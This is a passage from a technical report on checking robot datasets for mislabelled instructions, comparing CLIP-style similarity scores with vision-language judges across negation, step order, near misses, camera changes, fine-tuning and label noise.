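Oyama and colleagues trained the model to distinguish each clip from its reverse while keeping its embeddings close to the originals. This raised the figure from 55.5% to 63.2% without making ordinary searches worse. Bagad and Zisserman's recipe had reduced the same model's average success in ordinary searches from 58.4% to 44.8%. An auditor who fine-tunes a model to detect reversed actions should therefore check that it still detects wrong objects.

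#### What the first and last frames can recover

Comparing the first and last frames, as Cui and colleagues' difference score does, can reveal whether a drawer opened or closed, and it needs no video model. But this depends on recognising the drawer's state in each frame, and the models in the CompoSET test almost never passed when only an object's state changed. The comparison also fails when an arm opens a drawer and closes it again.

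Scoring every frame can help in that case. *LIV* (2023) describes a model trained on kitchen videos and tested on robot recordings, including one in which the robot opens a fridge and then closes it. The researchers plotted each frame's similarity to a sentence about opening the fridge and to the final image. The two curves moved in opposite directions, as they should. On other robot recordings, CLIP's curves were much noisier, and LIV also failed on some examples. These are individual plots, so they don't give an error rate.

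A small trained layer can also recover order from the frame embeddings. In *Order Matters* (2025), a standard classifier that ignores frame order recognised "closing bottle" 17% of the time and mistook it for "opening bottle" 60% of the time. A classifier that used the order recognised "closing bottle" more often and confused the two actions less. But it learned from labelled examples of both actions, which a similarity score does not need.

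### Negation

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but may hardly change its embedding. A picture of a red mug in a sink still matches most of the words in "the arm did not put the red mug in the sink". Captions seldom mention what is absent, so models have few examples of negation to learn from. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions in training data contain a negation.

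*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested models on 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. The models had to find pictures that contained one thing but not another, or choose between captions with negations, and many did no better than guessing.

Training on negated captions has not solved the problem. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) reports that models still have difficulty with negation after such training, and *Not Just What's There* argues that the improvements carry over poorly to other kinds of images. The method that raised the average CREPE score to 43.9 increased the negation score only from 47.8 to 48.1.

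Few robot instructions contain "not", but an auditor might use the word when writing alternative descriptions. "The red mug is not in the sink" is a poor alternative because it may score almost as high as the true description when the mug *is* in the sink. "The red mug is on the counter" is better because it describes something the camera can see.

### Wrong order of steps

"Put the mug in the sink, then turn on the tap" and "turn on the tap, then put the mug in the sink" mention the same objects and actions, so a model has to track the order in both the sentence and the video to tell them apart. *Test of Time* (2023) tested this on synthetic and real videos, using sentences that differed in "before" and "after". The video-language models did poorly at matching the sentences to the videos.

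In 2026, similarity scores still did not reliably detect events described in the wrong order. Oyama and colleagues tested their models on Vinoground, a video test in which the two captions differ only in the order of events. All the models scored below the 16.7% expected from guessing, although the authors' training added 2.4 percentage points.

There is some evidence from agents too. Huang and colleagues deliberately altered the match between episodes and instructions in three games, and found that the altered pairs still received high cosine scores. One error that concerned them was rewarding a later step when the agent hasn't completed the earlier ones.

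Splitting the description may work better than scoring it whole. An auditor could score each window of the episode against "put the mug in the sink" and "turn on the tap" separately, then check which score peaks first. The model only has to recognise each step, though noisy scores could still put a peak in the wrong place.

### Attempts that nearly succeed

A near miss can show the right object, colour and movement, and differ from a success only in whether the mug touches the bottom of the sink. That difference may cover a few pixels in a few frames. Ordinary contrastive training does little to make a model encode this difference, because a random caption from the batch will almost never describe the same scene with the mug an inch higher.

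Failed attempts can serve as hard negatives. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) describes a contrastive model trained on robot videos, using 12 frames from each episode. Its accuracy on simulated test episodes was 60.0% (±4.3) when failed attempts were used only as negative examples, and 72.6% (±7.1) when they were used more fully in training. The uncertainty is large, and the result doesn't show how many of the failures were near misses.

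Even models that describe the video in words have difficulty with such details. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave full marks although the video did not clearly show the toy resting there. Training a detector on near misses would require recordings of them, but operators often discard failed attempts.

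## How much do the camera and unfamiliar scenes change the scores, and does fine-tuning help?

A similarity score can change even when the agent does exactly the same thing. Suppose two cameras film an arm putting a red mug in a sink, and an auditor scores the recordings against the correct description and against "Put the blue bowl in the sink". The average cosines (invented) are as follows:

| Camera | Correct description | Wrong description |
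|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Side | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Side, with the arm hiding the mug | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A threshold of 0.26 works for the front camera. It would flag every episode from the side camera, because the new viewpoint lowered the scores of both the correct and the wrong description by 0.03. The correct description still scores 0.02 higher than the wrong one there, so lowering the threshold to 0.23 would fix the problem. But when the arm hides the mug, the correct description no longer scores higher, so no threshold can separate correctly labelled episodes from mislabelled ones.

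Mixing cameras also harms the ranking. If the scores from each camera follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.01, the AUROC is 0.92 for either the front camera or the unobstructed side camera alone. Pooling equal numbers of episodes from both reduces it to 0.77, because correct episodes from the side often score lower than mislabelled ones from the front.

Such changes can have three causes. A different viewpoint or crop can remove the sink from the picture, which lowers the score of every sentence that mentions a sink, whether true or false. The robot's arm can block the view of the object, which removes the evidence needed to tell a true sentence from a false one. The scene may also look unlike the model's training images, as a simulated kitchen does, so every description of it gets a low score.

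### Moving the camera

CLIP's image embeddings can depend more on the camera than on the task. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) embedded images of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE. The images grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot doesn't show how much a change of camera would change a similarity score, but it does show which images are neighbours. This suggests a problem for detectors such as MMPF that look up an episode's nearest neighbours, since many of those neighbours may show a different task from the same viewpoint.

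As a simplification, we can treat an image embedding as the sum of a part $a$ for what is happening and a part $b$ for the camera. The dot product with a description $t$ is then

$$(a+b)\cdot t=a\cdot t+b\cdot t.$$

The term $b\cdot t$ is the shift that makes a threshold chosen on one camera wrong for another. Subtracting the score of an alternative description $t'$ on the same frame removes only part of this shift, because the difference still contains $b\cdot(t-t')$. For example, a camera mounted low over the counter may raise the scores of all sentences about counters relative to those about sinks.

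Several studies from 2026 changed the camera while keeping the behaviour fixed. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) replayed 178 simulated episodes through four cameras, with identical movements and contacts, and tested a safety score based on a vision-language model that had no further training. The score showed a clear effect in the agent's first-person view (−0.447, with an interval from −0.706 to −0.204). The effect was −0.137 from a camera following the agent, and −0.080 and −0.049 from two overhead cameras. Distance did not explain the pattern. The first-person estimate had been −0.800 when the study included only three of its ten policies, so a small sample of agents can give a misleading idea of how much the camera matters.

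Camera changes also affect trained reward models. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), switching to a second camera changed rewards by 18.5% for ReWiND, an existing model, and by 3.2% for DiTaR, the study's own model. In another example, zooming in lowered one model's reward for much of an episode and raised another's. The direction of a shift can therefore depend on the model as well as the camera, although these rewards are not CLIP cosines. An auditor who changes the model or the camera should measure the scores again.

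#### Does averaging several cameras help?

If a dataset has several synchronised cameras, an auditor can score each view and average the results. Cui and colleagues recommend this because their scores for the same microwave-opening episodes differed between viewpoints. *RMTL* (2026) averages the scores from six cameras for its reward. The six views of a single frame had substantially different scores, and across two whole episodes the average was smoother than any one camera's score.

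Averaging a score over several camera views can make it smoother without making it more accurate. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) measured how often seven models ranked pairs of states in the same order as the true reward, using three views separately and then their average. Averaging beat the best single view for four of the seven models, but by at most two percentage points. The weakest model ranked about 45% of pairs correctly from each view but only 40.5% with the average. This makes sense if its scores leaned slightly towards the wrong order in every view, because averaging would remove random noise that sometimes produced the right order by chance.

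Averaging is also a poor choice when only one camera can see the object. Suppose one of six cameras shows that the object is a red mug, which gives the correct description a lead of 0.06 in that view and no lead in the other five. The average lead is 0.01. If the noise in the six views is independent, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.4 but the lead by a factor of six, so that one view alone would work better.

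A model that receives all the views together can learn which to use. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) adapts a robot reward model to do this and also gives it information about the cameras' geometry. On simulated tasks, its error in estimating progress was 41–69% lower than with averaged single-view predictions, and on real tasks with a fixed and a wrist-mounted camera it was about 21% lower. The geometric information may account for some of the gain. The study measured estimates of progress, so it doesn't show how many wrong descriptions the joint model would detect.

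Video encoders have the same problem. *MVR* (2026) notes that the camera angle can change video-text similarity for the same behaviour. To address this, it learns a score from the simulator's record of the state, using comparisons between videos shot from different angles. The state includes the positions of joints and objects, which don't depend on the camera. Robot datasets usually contain joint positions but often lack the object positions that many descriptions refer to.

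### When the arm hides the object

The gripper often blocks the camera's view in robot recordings because it has to be next to an object to move it. Cui and colleagues plotted their similarity score for real recordings of a robot opening a refrigerator's two doors, a microwave, a cabinet, an oven and a drawer. The curves were sensitive to the arm blocking the view and to how the pictures were cropped. These are individual examples, so they don't provide an error rate. Cui and colleagues say they often had to remove the arm from the camera's view, and suggest cutting it out of the picture and filling in the gap automatically.

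Painting over the arm is risky for a label check because the program has to fill in what is hidden behind it, and could add a mug to the sink or remove one that is there. It is safer to use a frame in which the arm has moved away. There won't be one if the operator stopped recording as soon as the gripper opened, so it would help to keep recording for another second or two.

A different camera may also help. In *ROVER* (2025), all the methods estimated progress on manipulation tasks better from a camera on the robot's wrist than from fixed cameras to the left and right, probably because the object or gripper was sometimes hidden from the fixed cameras. These methods use generative models, but a hidden object is missing from the picture whichever model scores it. However, a wrist camera's close view of the gripper may not show whether the mug is in the sink or beside it.

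### Scenes that look unlike the training images

CLIP learned from images on the internet, where plain simulator graphics are probably rare. To test how much this matters for their kneeling humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues gave the robot and the background more realistic colours, and swapped a camera that moved with the robot for a fixed one angled slightly downwards. A person then watched the trained agents and counted an episode as a success if the robot knelt for at least half of it.

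| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Modified | Original | 91% |
| Modified | Modified | 100% |

The textures made a much larger difference than the camera. But there was no test of the new camera with the original textures, so we don't know how much moving the camera would have helped on its own.

These are success rates of trained policies, and a small improvement in a score can change them greatly. When Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP model, the agreement between the scores and human labels of individual frames improved smoothly with size, but the agents' success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The jump from 36% to 91% may therefore reflect a modest change in how well CLIP recognises kneeling.

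Conversely, a score that fails to train an agent might still be useful to an auditor. In MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues could not train an agent with the original plain graphics, but with realistic textures the agents always succeeded for most settings of the goal-baseline correction. Even with the plain graphics, the reward was highest when the car was roughly at the top of the hill, which might be enough for a check of the last frame.

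#### Searching a simulated kitchen

Cui and colleagues tested similarity scores more directly, by using them to search recordings for frames in which the robot had reached a goal. Their main experiment, in the simulated Franka Kitchen, had four steps:

1. They trained expert policies for tasks such as turning a burner knob or opening a microwave, then added random noise to the actions to get both successes and failures.
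2. They specified each goal with a sentence or with pictures: images of the same kitchen, images from the internet, or drawings.
3. They ranked every recorded frame by how well its change from the first frame matched the desired change.
4. They counted how many of the 25 highest-ranked frames showed the goal achieved.

The table gives CLIP's results, averaged over six tasks. Picking frames at random from the recordings of a single task would score 11.4%.

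| Goal specified by | Searching one task's recordings | Searching all tasks' recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Images from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| A sentence | 9.8% | 0.0% |

When given sentences, CLIP did no better than chance on average, with 9.8% of its top frames showing the goal, but results varied widely between tasks. For one hinged door, 46% of the top frames showed the goal, compared with 5.3% of all frames. For the sliding door, only 4% of the top frames did, although a third of all frames showed the door open. An auditor relying on this score would do well with the hinged door and worse than guessing with the sliding door, and would have to check some episodes by hand to discover the difference.

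The image embeddings contained useful information, because they gave 90.8% when the goals were pictures of the kitchen. Some of that success comes from matching the room's appearance, since pictures from the internet did much worse. Sentences did far worse still, which suggests that comparing images with text is a large part of the problem. These experiments may slightly understate how well text can work, because they mainly used cosine similarity rather than straight-line distance, which suited sentences better.

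They also searched hand-held camera videos of people opening seven kinds of object, such as drawers, laptops and ovens. The people's hands often blocked the view. The goals were frames from real videos, so this experiment tested only the image encoder. When the search covered one kind of object, 47.1% of CLIP's top 25 frames showed the goal, compared with 89.7% for ResNet-50 and 89.6% for MoCo, two image models trained on the smaller ImageNet collection. When all seven kinds were mixed together, the scores fell to 6.0% for CLIP, 49.1% for ResNet-50 and 54.7% for MoCo.

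CLIP had been the best of the three models in the simulated kitchen with pictures of the same scene, so its good result in one setting didn't carry over to another. This comparison dates from 2022 and newer models may do better, but an auditor should still compare models on the dataset that needs checking.

### Fine-tuning on about a thousand pairs

Fine-tuning can teach a model what the objects and actions look like in a particular setting. *Towards a Unified Agent with Foundation Models* (Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most relevant evidence, because it measures how accurately a fine-tuned CLIP accepted true descriptions and rejected false ones. Two fixed cameras filmed a simulated arm stacking a red, a blue and a green object in a basket. The nine possible descriptions had the form "The robot is grasping X" or "The X is on top of Y".

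Before fine-tuning, CLIP's scores for correct and wrong descriptions were too similar for a threshold to separate them. Di Palo and colleagues therefore collected images of the objects in various arrangements and used the simulator's record of the objects' positions to write a true description of each image. They fine-tuned CLIP on datasets of different sizes and measured precision and recall with the threshold at 0.8. Both tended to rise with the logarithm of the number of image-description pairs, so going from 100 to 1,000 pairs would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. They concluded that about 1,000 pairs were enough for their tasks.

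One thousand pairs for nine sentences is about 111 per sentence. At that rate, the 551 commands in DIAL's dataset would need about 61,000 pairs, which is probably an overestimate because many of the commands share objects and verbs. Still, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,600 pairs, and their model's top-ranked description was correct only 68% of the time. The number needed depends on how varied the episodes and descriptions are, so an auditor should plot a similar curve and stop labelling when it flattens.

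Di Palo and colleagues tested the model with fixed cameras and the same three objects it saw in training. They report that it also correctly matched descriptions to real images of a robot arm and a human hand stacking objects. This is encouraging, but it comes from a demonstration, without an error rate. Fine-tuning on ordinary images doesn't always make a model robust to camera changes. When the field of view changed in *AnyviewMeter*'s simulated cube-picking task, a model fine-tuned with camera information had about 21% less error than one fine-tuned on the images alone.

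#### Why Di Palo and colleagues preferred precision

In this study, the positive class is a description that matches the image. Low precision means the model accepts false descriptions, so the agent receives rewards for things it didn't do, which can disrupt learning. Low recall means the model misses some real successes, so the agent just needs more episodes. Di Palo and colleagues chose 0.8 because it worked best after fine-tuning, and they considered high precision more important than high recall.

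Huang and colleagues' finding about undeserved rewards also supports a strict threshold, but the case for one is weaker in a label check because the dataset is usually fixed. An agent in a simulator can make up for a missed success by trying again, whereas a laboratory may have no way to replace a deleted episode.

### Better policies are weak evidence of better label checks

Other studies adapted similarity scores to robots but evaluated them mainly by using them to train agents. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes inaccurate rewards mainly to domain shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and those it has to score. In one example, an agent learning to open a door moved its gripper to where it would end up after opening the door, without touching the handle. A label check using the same score might accept such an attempt as successful.

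Their remedy leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small trainable network after each encoder. The adjusted score is the cosine between the outputs of these two networks. For a frame $o^+$ from a successful episode and a frame $o^-$ from a failed one, training reduces the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\ r(o^-)-r(o^+)+\delta\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the adjusted score. The loss is zero once the successful frame leads by at least $\delta$. A similar loss makes later frames of a successful episode score higher than earlier ones. The simulator reports which episodes succeeded. Before the first success, the method can instead rank frames by how close their embeddings are to that of a goal image.

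Fu and colleagues trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks, using LIV as the underlying model. They added "relay" exploration, in which a second agent that does not use the similarity score takes turns controlling the arm.

| Agent's training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Task reward and original LIV score | 28% |
| The same, with relay exploration | 54% |
| Adjusted score and relay exploration | 70% |
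| The same, with a goal image | 76% |

The agents did worse with the original score than with no similarity score, while the adjusted score improved on relay exploration by 16 to 22 percentage points. These figures don't measure how well the score detects a wrong description.

The adjusted score may also fail to detect a description that names the wrong object or action. Fu and colleagues trained the added networks separately for each task, with a single instruction. The text embedding was therefore the same in every training example for a task, so the networks could learn to recognise successful frames without using the instruction's meaning. The score could still help find failed attempts at a known task. Detecting wrong descriptions would require training on several descriptions and penalising the false ones.

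#### Robotic-CLIP

*Robotic-CLIP* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, about 309,000 videos of actions with their descriptions. About 71% come from Something-Something, a collection of videos of people handling everyday objects, and the rest come from two robot datasets. An automatic detector finds the objects named in each description, and the model receives a mask that marks them in the picture. The model is trained on two frames from each video to match them with the right description in the batch, and to place the later frame closer to that description than the earlier frame.

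Robotic-CLIP improved results on several robot tasks. A real robot using it grasped a named object placed alone 53% of the time, compared with 42% using ordinary CLIP. In the simulated kitchen, policies using Robotic-CLIP succeeded 13.3% of the time (±4.1), compared with 1.3% for CLIP. But Alpha-CLIP, the earlier model that introduced the masks, already reached 12.6% (±4.5), so training on actions added almost nothing measurable in the kitchen.

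Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the similarity between frames and descriptions for several tasks, and it rose as the action progressed. The training encourages this rise, and the plots include only matching descriptions. If the score for "close the drawer" rises just as much while the arm opens the drawer, the rise is useless for checking labels.

The way the method handles verbs is a bigger concern. Both of the original encoders stay frozen, and the only new component is a network that computes an action embedding $e_{\text{action}}$ from the two frames. This embedding then replaces the action word in the description:

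$$e'=e\odot(1-m)+e_{\text{action}}\odot m.$$

Here $e$ contains the embeddings of the words, $m$ is 1 for the action word and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If an auditor scored episodes this way, "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" would become identical, because the same two frames would supply the verb in both. Leaving out the replacement would avoid this, but the auditor would then be using Alpha-CLIP's frozen encoders, without any benefit from the training on actions. Robotic-CLIP may therefore be unsuitable for finding wrong verbs, even if it is useful for controlling robots.

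#### Learning to ignore the camera

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to separate the scene from the viewpoint, using only 500 simulated images. One encoder produces a code for the scene and another produces a code for the view. During training, a decoder receives the scene code from one image and the view code from another, and must draw the first scene from the second viewpoint. This favours scene codes that leave out the camera's position. After training, they discard the view encoder and use the scene encoder for the similarity score.

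After this training, the embeddings grouped by task instead of by viewpoint. The test was again a plot of simulated tasks, and the other results are policy success rates, so the effect on label checking is unknown. One clear advantage for an auditor is that redrawing a scene from another viewpoint doesn't depend on its description, so wrong descriptions can't corrupt that part of the training.

### What if the training descriptions are wrong?

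An auditor usually has only the suspect dataset to fine-tune a model on. Di Palo and colleagues avoided this problem because their simulator supplied true descriptions. On real recordings, fine-tuning would bring some mislabelled episodes closer to their wrong descriptions, which could hide the errors the auditor is looking for.

Random errors should do limited damage if the model has plenty of data. As explained earlier, the best possible contrastive score for an image $x$ and a description $c$ depends on $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, which equals $p(c\mid x)/p(c)$. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common tasks, and 30% of descriptions are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine tasks. A recording of the mug going into the sink then has the correct description 70% of the time and each wrong one 3.3% of the time. For an ideal model, $p(c\mid x)/p(c)$ would be 21 times as high for the correct description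 as for each wrong one, which is a cosine lead of 0.03 at $\tau=0.01$.

Errors that follow a consistent pattern do more harm. Suppose an annotator wrote "put the mug in the sink" for 30% of the episodes in which the arm took it out, and made no other errors. For recordings of the arm taking the mug out, the ideal model would favour the correct description by only 4.3 to 1, a lead of about 0.015. If the annotator made the mistake every time, the training data would contain no correct examples of that action, and the model would learn the wrong meaning.

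These calculations assume a model that learns general patterns. A large model fine-tuned on a few thousand pairs can instead memorise individual pairs, including mislabelled ones, and then give them high scores. Splitting the dataset into parts and scoring each part with a model fine-tuned on the others, as in Confident Learning, ensures that no model scores an episode it trained on. All recordings from one session should stay in the same part, because near-duplicates with the same error could otherwise appear in both the training data and the scored data. Held-out scoring doesn't help with an error that an annotator repeated throughout the dataset.

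Noisy training data can still be better than none. MineCLIP outperformed CLIP on its four main Minecraft tasks, although nobody had checked the transcripts it learned from. But fine-tuning on checked pairs is safest. At one minute each, a person could check 1,000 pairs in about 17 hours, and could correct the wrong ones instead of discarding them. Choosing pairs by their original CLIP scores would be quicker, but it would mostly select examples that CLIP already handles well, along with any errors it scores highly.

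### Cheaper remedies

Setting a separate threshold for each camera requires no training. With the method described earlier, the auditor needs 99 correct episodes per camera for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a laboratory with four cameras would need to check about 400 episodes. Separate thresholds correct for a shift in the scores, but they can't make up for evidence that a camera didn't capture.

Separate thresholds are impractical for collections from many contributors. The community datasets in *SmolVLA* contain only about 48 episodes each on average. Checking 99 episodes from each dataset would take more than twice as many as exist, even if every dataset used only one camera. An auditor could instead subtract each camera's median score from the scores of its episodes, then apply one threshold to all the results. In the example at the start of this section, this would remove the 0.03 difference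 between the unobstructed cameras, provided that both had similar shares of errors. It would fail if a camera filmed only one task and every episode was mislabelled, because the errors would not stand out from the median.

The correction can also be applied to the embeddings. Subtracting each camera's average image embedding removes $b$, the camera's part in the formula above. It also removes whatever else the camera's recordings have in common, so it works best if every camera filmed a similar mix of tasks. Subtracting the embedding of each episode's first frame removes $b$ without this requirement, but has the weaknesses described earlier. These corrections are easy to compare on a checked sample.

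Zhou and colleagues filter out background noise with a threshold set at a chosen quantile of the scores from an agent's first 10,000 steps, when it has learned little. An auditor could also estimate the background level for a camera by scoring its recordings against false descriptions taken from other tasks, which needs almost no manual work. If the stored descriptions from that camera score no higher than the false ones, the score doesn't separate true descriptions from false ones there, and changing the threshold won't help.

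An auditor can test individual episodes by cropping a few per cent from the edges of the frames and scoring them again. Suppose the stored description scores 0.01 higher than the best alternative on the original frames, but 0.01 lower after a crop that leaves the mug and sink fully visible. The result then depends on framing unrelated to the action, so a person should watch the episode.

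## Do models that answer questions about the video detect errors better?

A vision-language judge takes in the frames and the description together and answers whether the description is true. In the closest comparison, which used one set of videos, similarity scores and a judge both recognised objects well, but the judge was better at recognising actions and the order of events. There is no comparable test on a robot dataset with known labelling errors, and judges also make many mistakes.

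### How a judge works

A contrastive model encodes the whole episode as one vector without using the description, so the same vector has to work for any description an auditor might check. The model compares video and text only through a single dot product. A judge keeps several vectors for each frame and processes them together with the question in a language model, whose attention layers can relate each word to particular parts of particular frames. Given "Did the robot put the red mug in the sink?", the judge can link "in" to the region of the last frame where the mug meets the sink, then compare that region with the first frame.

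The answer can also serve as a score. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next word, and an auditor needs only the logits for "false" and "true", $z_0$ and $z_1$. RoboJev, the success detector that Chen released in October 2026, converts them into a probability:

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{\exp((z_1+b_1)/T)}{\exp((z_0+b_0)/T)+\exp((z_1+b_1)/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is 0.9, and the corrections $b_0$ and $b_1$ are almost zero. If "true" leads by 2, the probability is 90%. This softmax is over two answers about one description rather than over alternative descriptions, so the auditor needs no list of alternatives, and a correct paraphrase can't take probability from the stored sentence.

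A judge still depends on its image encoder, which is often trained contrastively. If the encoder produces the same vectors for a mug in the sink and a mug just above it, the language model cannot distinguish the two.

### SuccessVQA: success as a yes-or-no question

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) introduced SuccessVQA, a forerunner of today's robot judges. Named after visual question answering, it turns each task into a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They fine-tuned Flamingo, a generative model with 3 billion parameters, to answer "yes" or "no" about eight-frame clips that people had annotated.

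In a simulated household, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 85.0% on familiar tasks performed by new agents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. Human raters, who sometimes disagreed, would get about 88%. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's balanced accuracy dropped to 59.3%, and that of a classifier built for the household dropped to 49.9%.

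Du and colleagues also ran tests with a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears. Switching to a camera on the other side of the workspace lowered Flamingo's accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task, and that of the purpose-built classifiers by 11 to 48 points. This is good evidence that a judge can tolerate a new viewpoint, but the comparison did not include similarity scores.

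Flamingo also needed a lot of training on data from the setting it was judging. Without it, the model was close to chance in the household and on videos of people doing everyday tasks. After fine-tuning on the everyday videos, it scored 99% on the training clips but only 62% on clips from unseen videos. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, had similar trouble with another generative model, MiniGPT-4. A handful of recordings from the test setting could train an accurate detector, but the detector transferred poorly between environments.

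### I-FailSense: training on mismatched instructions

*I-FailSense* is closer to a label check, because half of its examples are mismatches within one type of task, such as "lift the blue block" for an arm that lifts the red one. Most of its training data came from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks. The method has four steps:

1. Arrange frames from the episode side by side in a single image, with one row per camera.
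2. Fine-tune PaliGemma 2, a model with 3 billion parameters, to answer "success" or "fail". This uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the model unchanged.
3. Freeze the model and attach three small classifiers to different layers of its language component. Train only these classifiers.
4. Take a vote in which each classifier has one vote and the model's own answer has two. The model's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

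The researchers then tested the method on real recordings from DROID, using random wrong instructions in half of the recording-instruction pairs. The table gives ordinary accuracy.

| Judge | CALVIN, one camera | DROID, two cameras |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 57.6% | 58.0% |
| PaliGemma 2, no extra training | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| I-FailSense, trained on CALVIN | 90.6% | 62.0% |
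| I-FailSense, classifiers trained on DROID | Not tested | 74.3% |

Training the classifiers in simulation helped little on real recordings until the researchers retrained them on DROID, and even then they only matched an untuned model from another family. The DROID test has only 276 pairs, so a difference of one percentage point is not meaningful.

An auditor using these models would get many false alarms, which the accuracy doesn't show. The study reports precision and recall with correct pairs as the positive class, but we can convert them into the shares of wrong and correct instructions that each model rejected. On DROID, Qwen2.5-VL rejected 91% of the wrong instructions and 40% of the correct ones. The retrained I-FailSense rejected 79% and 30%. If 3% of the episodes in a dataset were mislabelled, only about 7% of those that either model flagged would be mislabelled. I-FailSense did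 much better on CALVIN, where it rejected 87% of the wrong instructions and 6% of the correct ones. At the same noise rate, about 32% of the episodes it flagged would be mislabelled.

The study also reports that I-FailSense detected 89% of failures in RLBench, a simulator it had not trained on, compared with 70% for a model trained on that kind of failure. But all 400 test episodes were failures, so a model that always answered "fail" would have scored 100%. *FailBench* later tested a released version of I-FailSense on 13 sets of episodes containing both successes and failures, and the model's balanced accuracy was 50%.

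### RoboJev: a recent success detector

RoboJev takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from each additional camera. Chen started from a 27-billion-parameter judge, JEV-27B-VL, and fine-tuned its language component on 52,598 episodes. About a fifth of these were community recordings labelled by other models. These recordings were included only if two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, confidently agreed.

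The first of three tests used SO-101 arms in an environment that also appeared in training, the second used laboratories and robots left out of the robot-specific training, and the third used community videos with clear outcomes. The figures are balanced accuracy, except in the community row, which shows ordinary accuracy.

| Test | Episodes | RoboJev | JEV-27B-VL, same frames | GPT-6 Astra, four frames |
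|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| Clear community videos | 135 | 93.3% | Not reported | 92.6% |

The robot training helped in the familiar setting but not in unseen laboratories, where RoboJev had an AUROC of 0.890 and its base model had 0.900. The SO-101 result also somewhat overstates RoboJev's performance, because only 80 of the episodes come from tasks that were not in the robot-specific training. On those, RoboJev reached 92.5%, while Astra and Sol reached 96.3% with fewer frames. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing the model, so none of these tests was fully blind.

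Using several frames mattered. With only the final frame from each camera, RoboJev's AUROC in the unseen laboratories fell to 0.776.

RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable there. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate grew from 3 to 15 percentage points, and the model often gave successful episodes too low a probability. A threshold of 50% would flag too many correct episodes, so the threshold for a judge needs to be checked locally, just like the threshold for a similarity score.

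All three tests measure success detection. Chen included mismatched instructions in the training data but did not measure how many RoboJev detects.

### Where judges go wrong

*FailBench* evaluates 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Five of the judges had extra training in detecting robot failures, and each did worse on average than the general model it started from, though for two of them the difference was under half a percentage point.

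Accuracy depended heavily on what the judge had to see. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts make contact, no judge exceeded 60%. On household recordings in which the arm moved the wrong object or left something in the wrong state or place, Gemini reached 79% and GPT-4o 57%. These household failures came from altering successful recordings, so they are not natural mistakes. In an informal review of some of the errors, the researchers found that judges usually noticed a wrong object or colour but missed slipping grasps and objects released in the wrong place. Similarity scores are also best at detecting wrong objects and poor at detecting near misses.

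Gemma 4, the judge whose reasoning was examined, tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. In one episode the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but its reasoning included the claim that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. GPT-4o had the opposite bias on the DROID pairs in *I-FailSense*, where it rejected 79% of the correct instructions, so an auditor can't assume that a judge errs in a particular direction.

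Enlarging the important part of the picture helped a little. Gemini first looked at four frames and drew a box around the region that would show the outcome, then judged the cropped video. Its average accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong.

#### The same question in different words

A judge's verdict can also depend on the description's wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored 2,390 real robot recordings with about nine paraphrases each. When one paraphrase changed "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl", a model's score went from one end of a five-point scale to the other.

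Verdicts were least stable when the paraphrase turned an action into a goal state, or the reverse. One such rewording switched the verdict between failure and success 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 10% for GPT-5.1 and about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two smaller models trained to score robot videos were about as stable as Claude, at 4% to 5%. An auditor can ask about each episode in two or three wordings and send the episode to a person if the answers disagree, though each extra wording adds to the cost.

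### The same videos scored both ways

These benchmarks use different episodes, errors and noise rates, so comparing their results can't show whether judges detect errors better than similarity scores do. For example, the similarity score's result on LIBERO-Object and I-FailSense's result on CALVIN use different measures, and the errors differ in difficulty. Holk and colleagues, who planted wrong instructions in robot data, did not include a judge in their comparison.

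Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, did test both kinds of model on the same videos. Their collection has more than 4,000 videos from a simulated home, Minecraft and the real world, showing between one and eight actions. Each test gave a model a video and a short list of descriptions, and the model had to pick the right one. There were three models:

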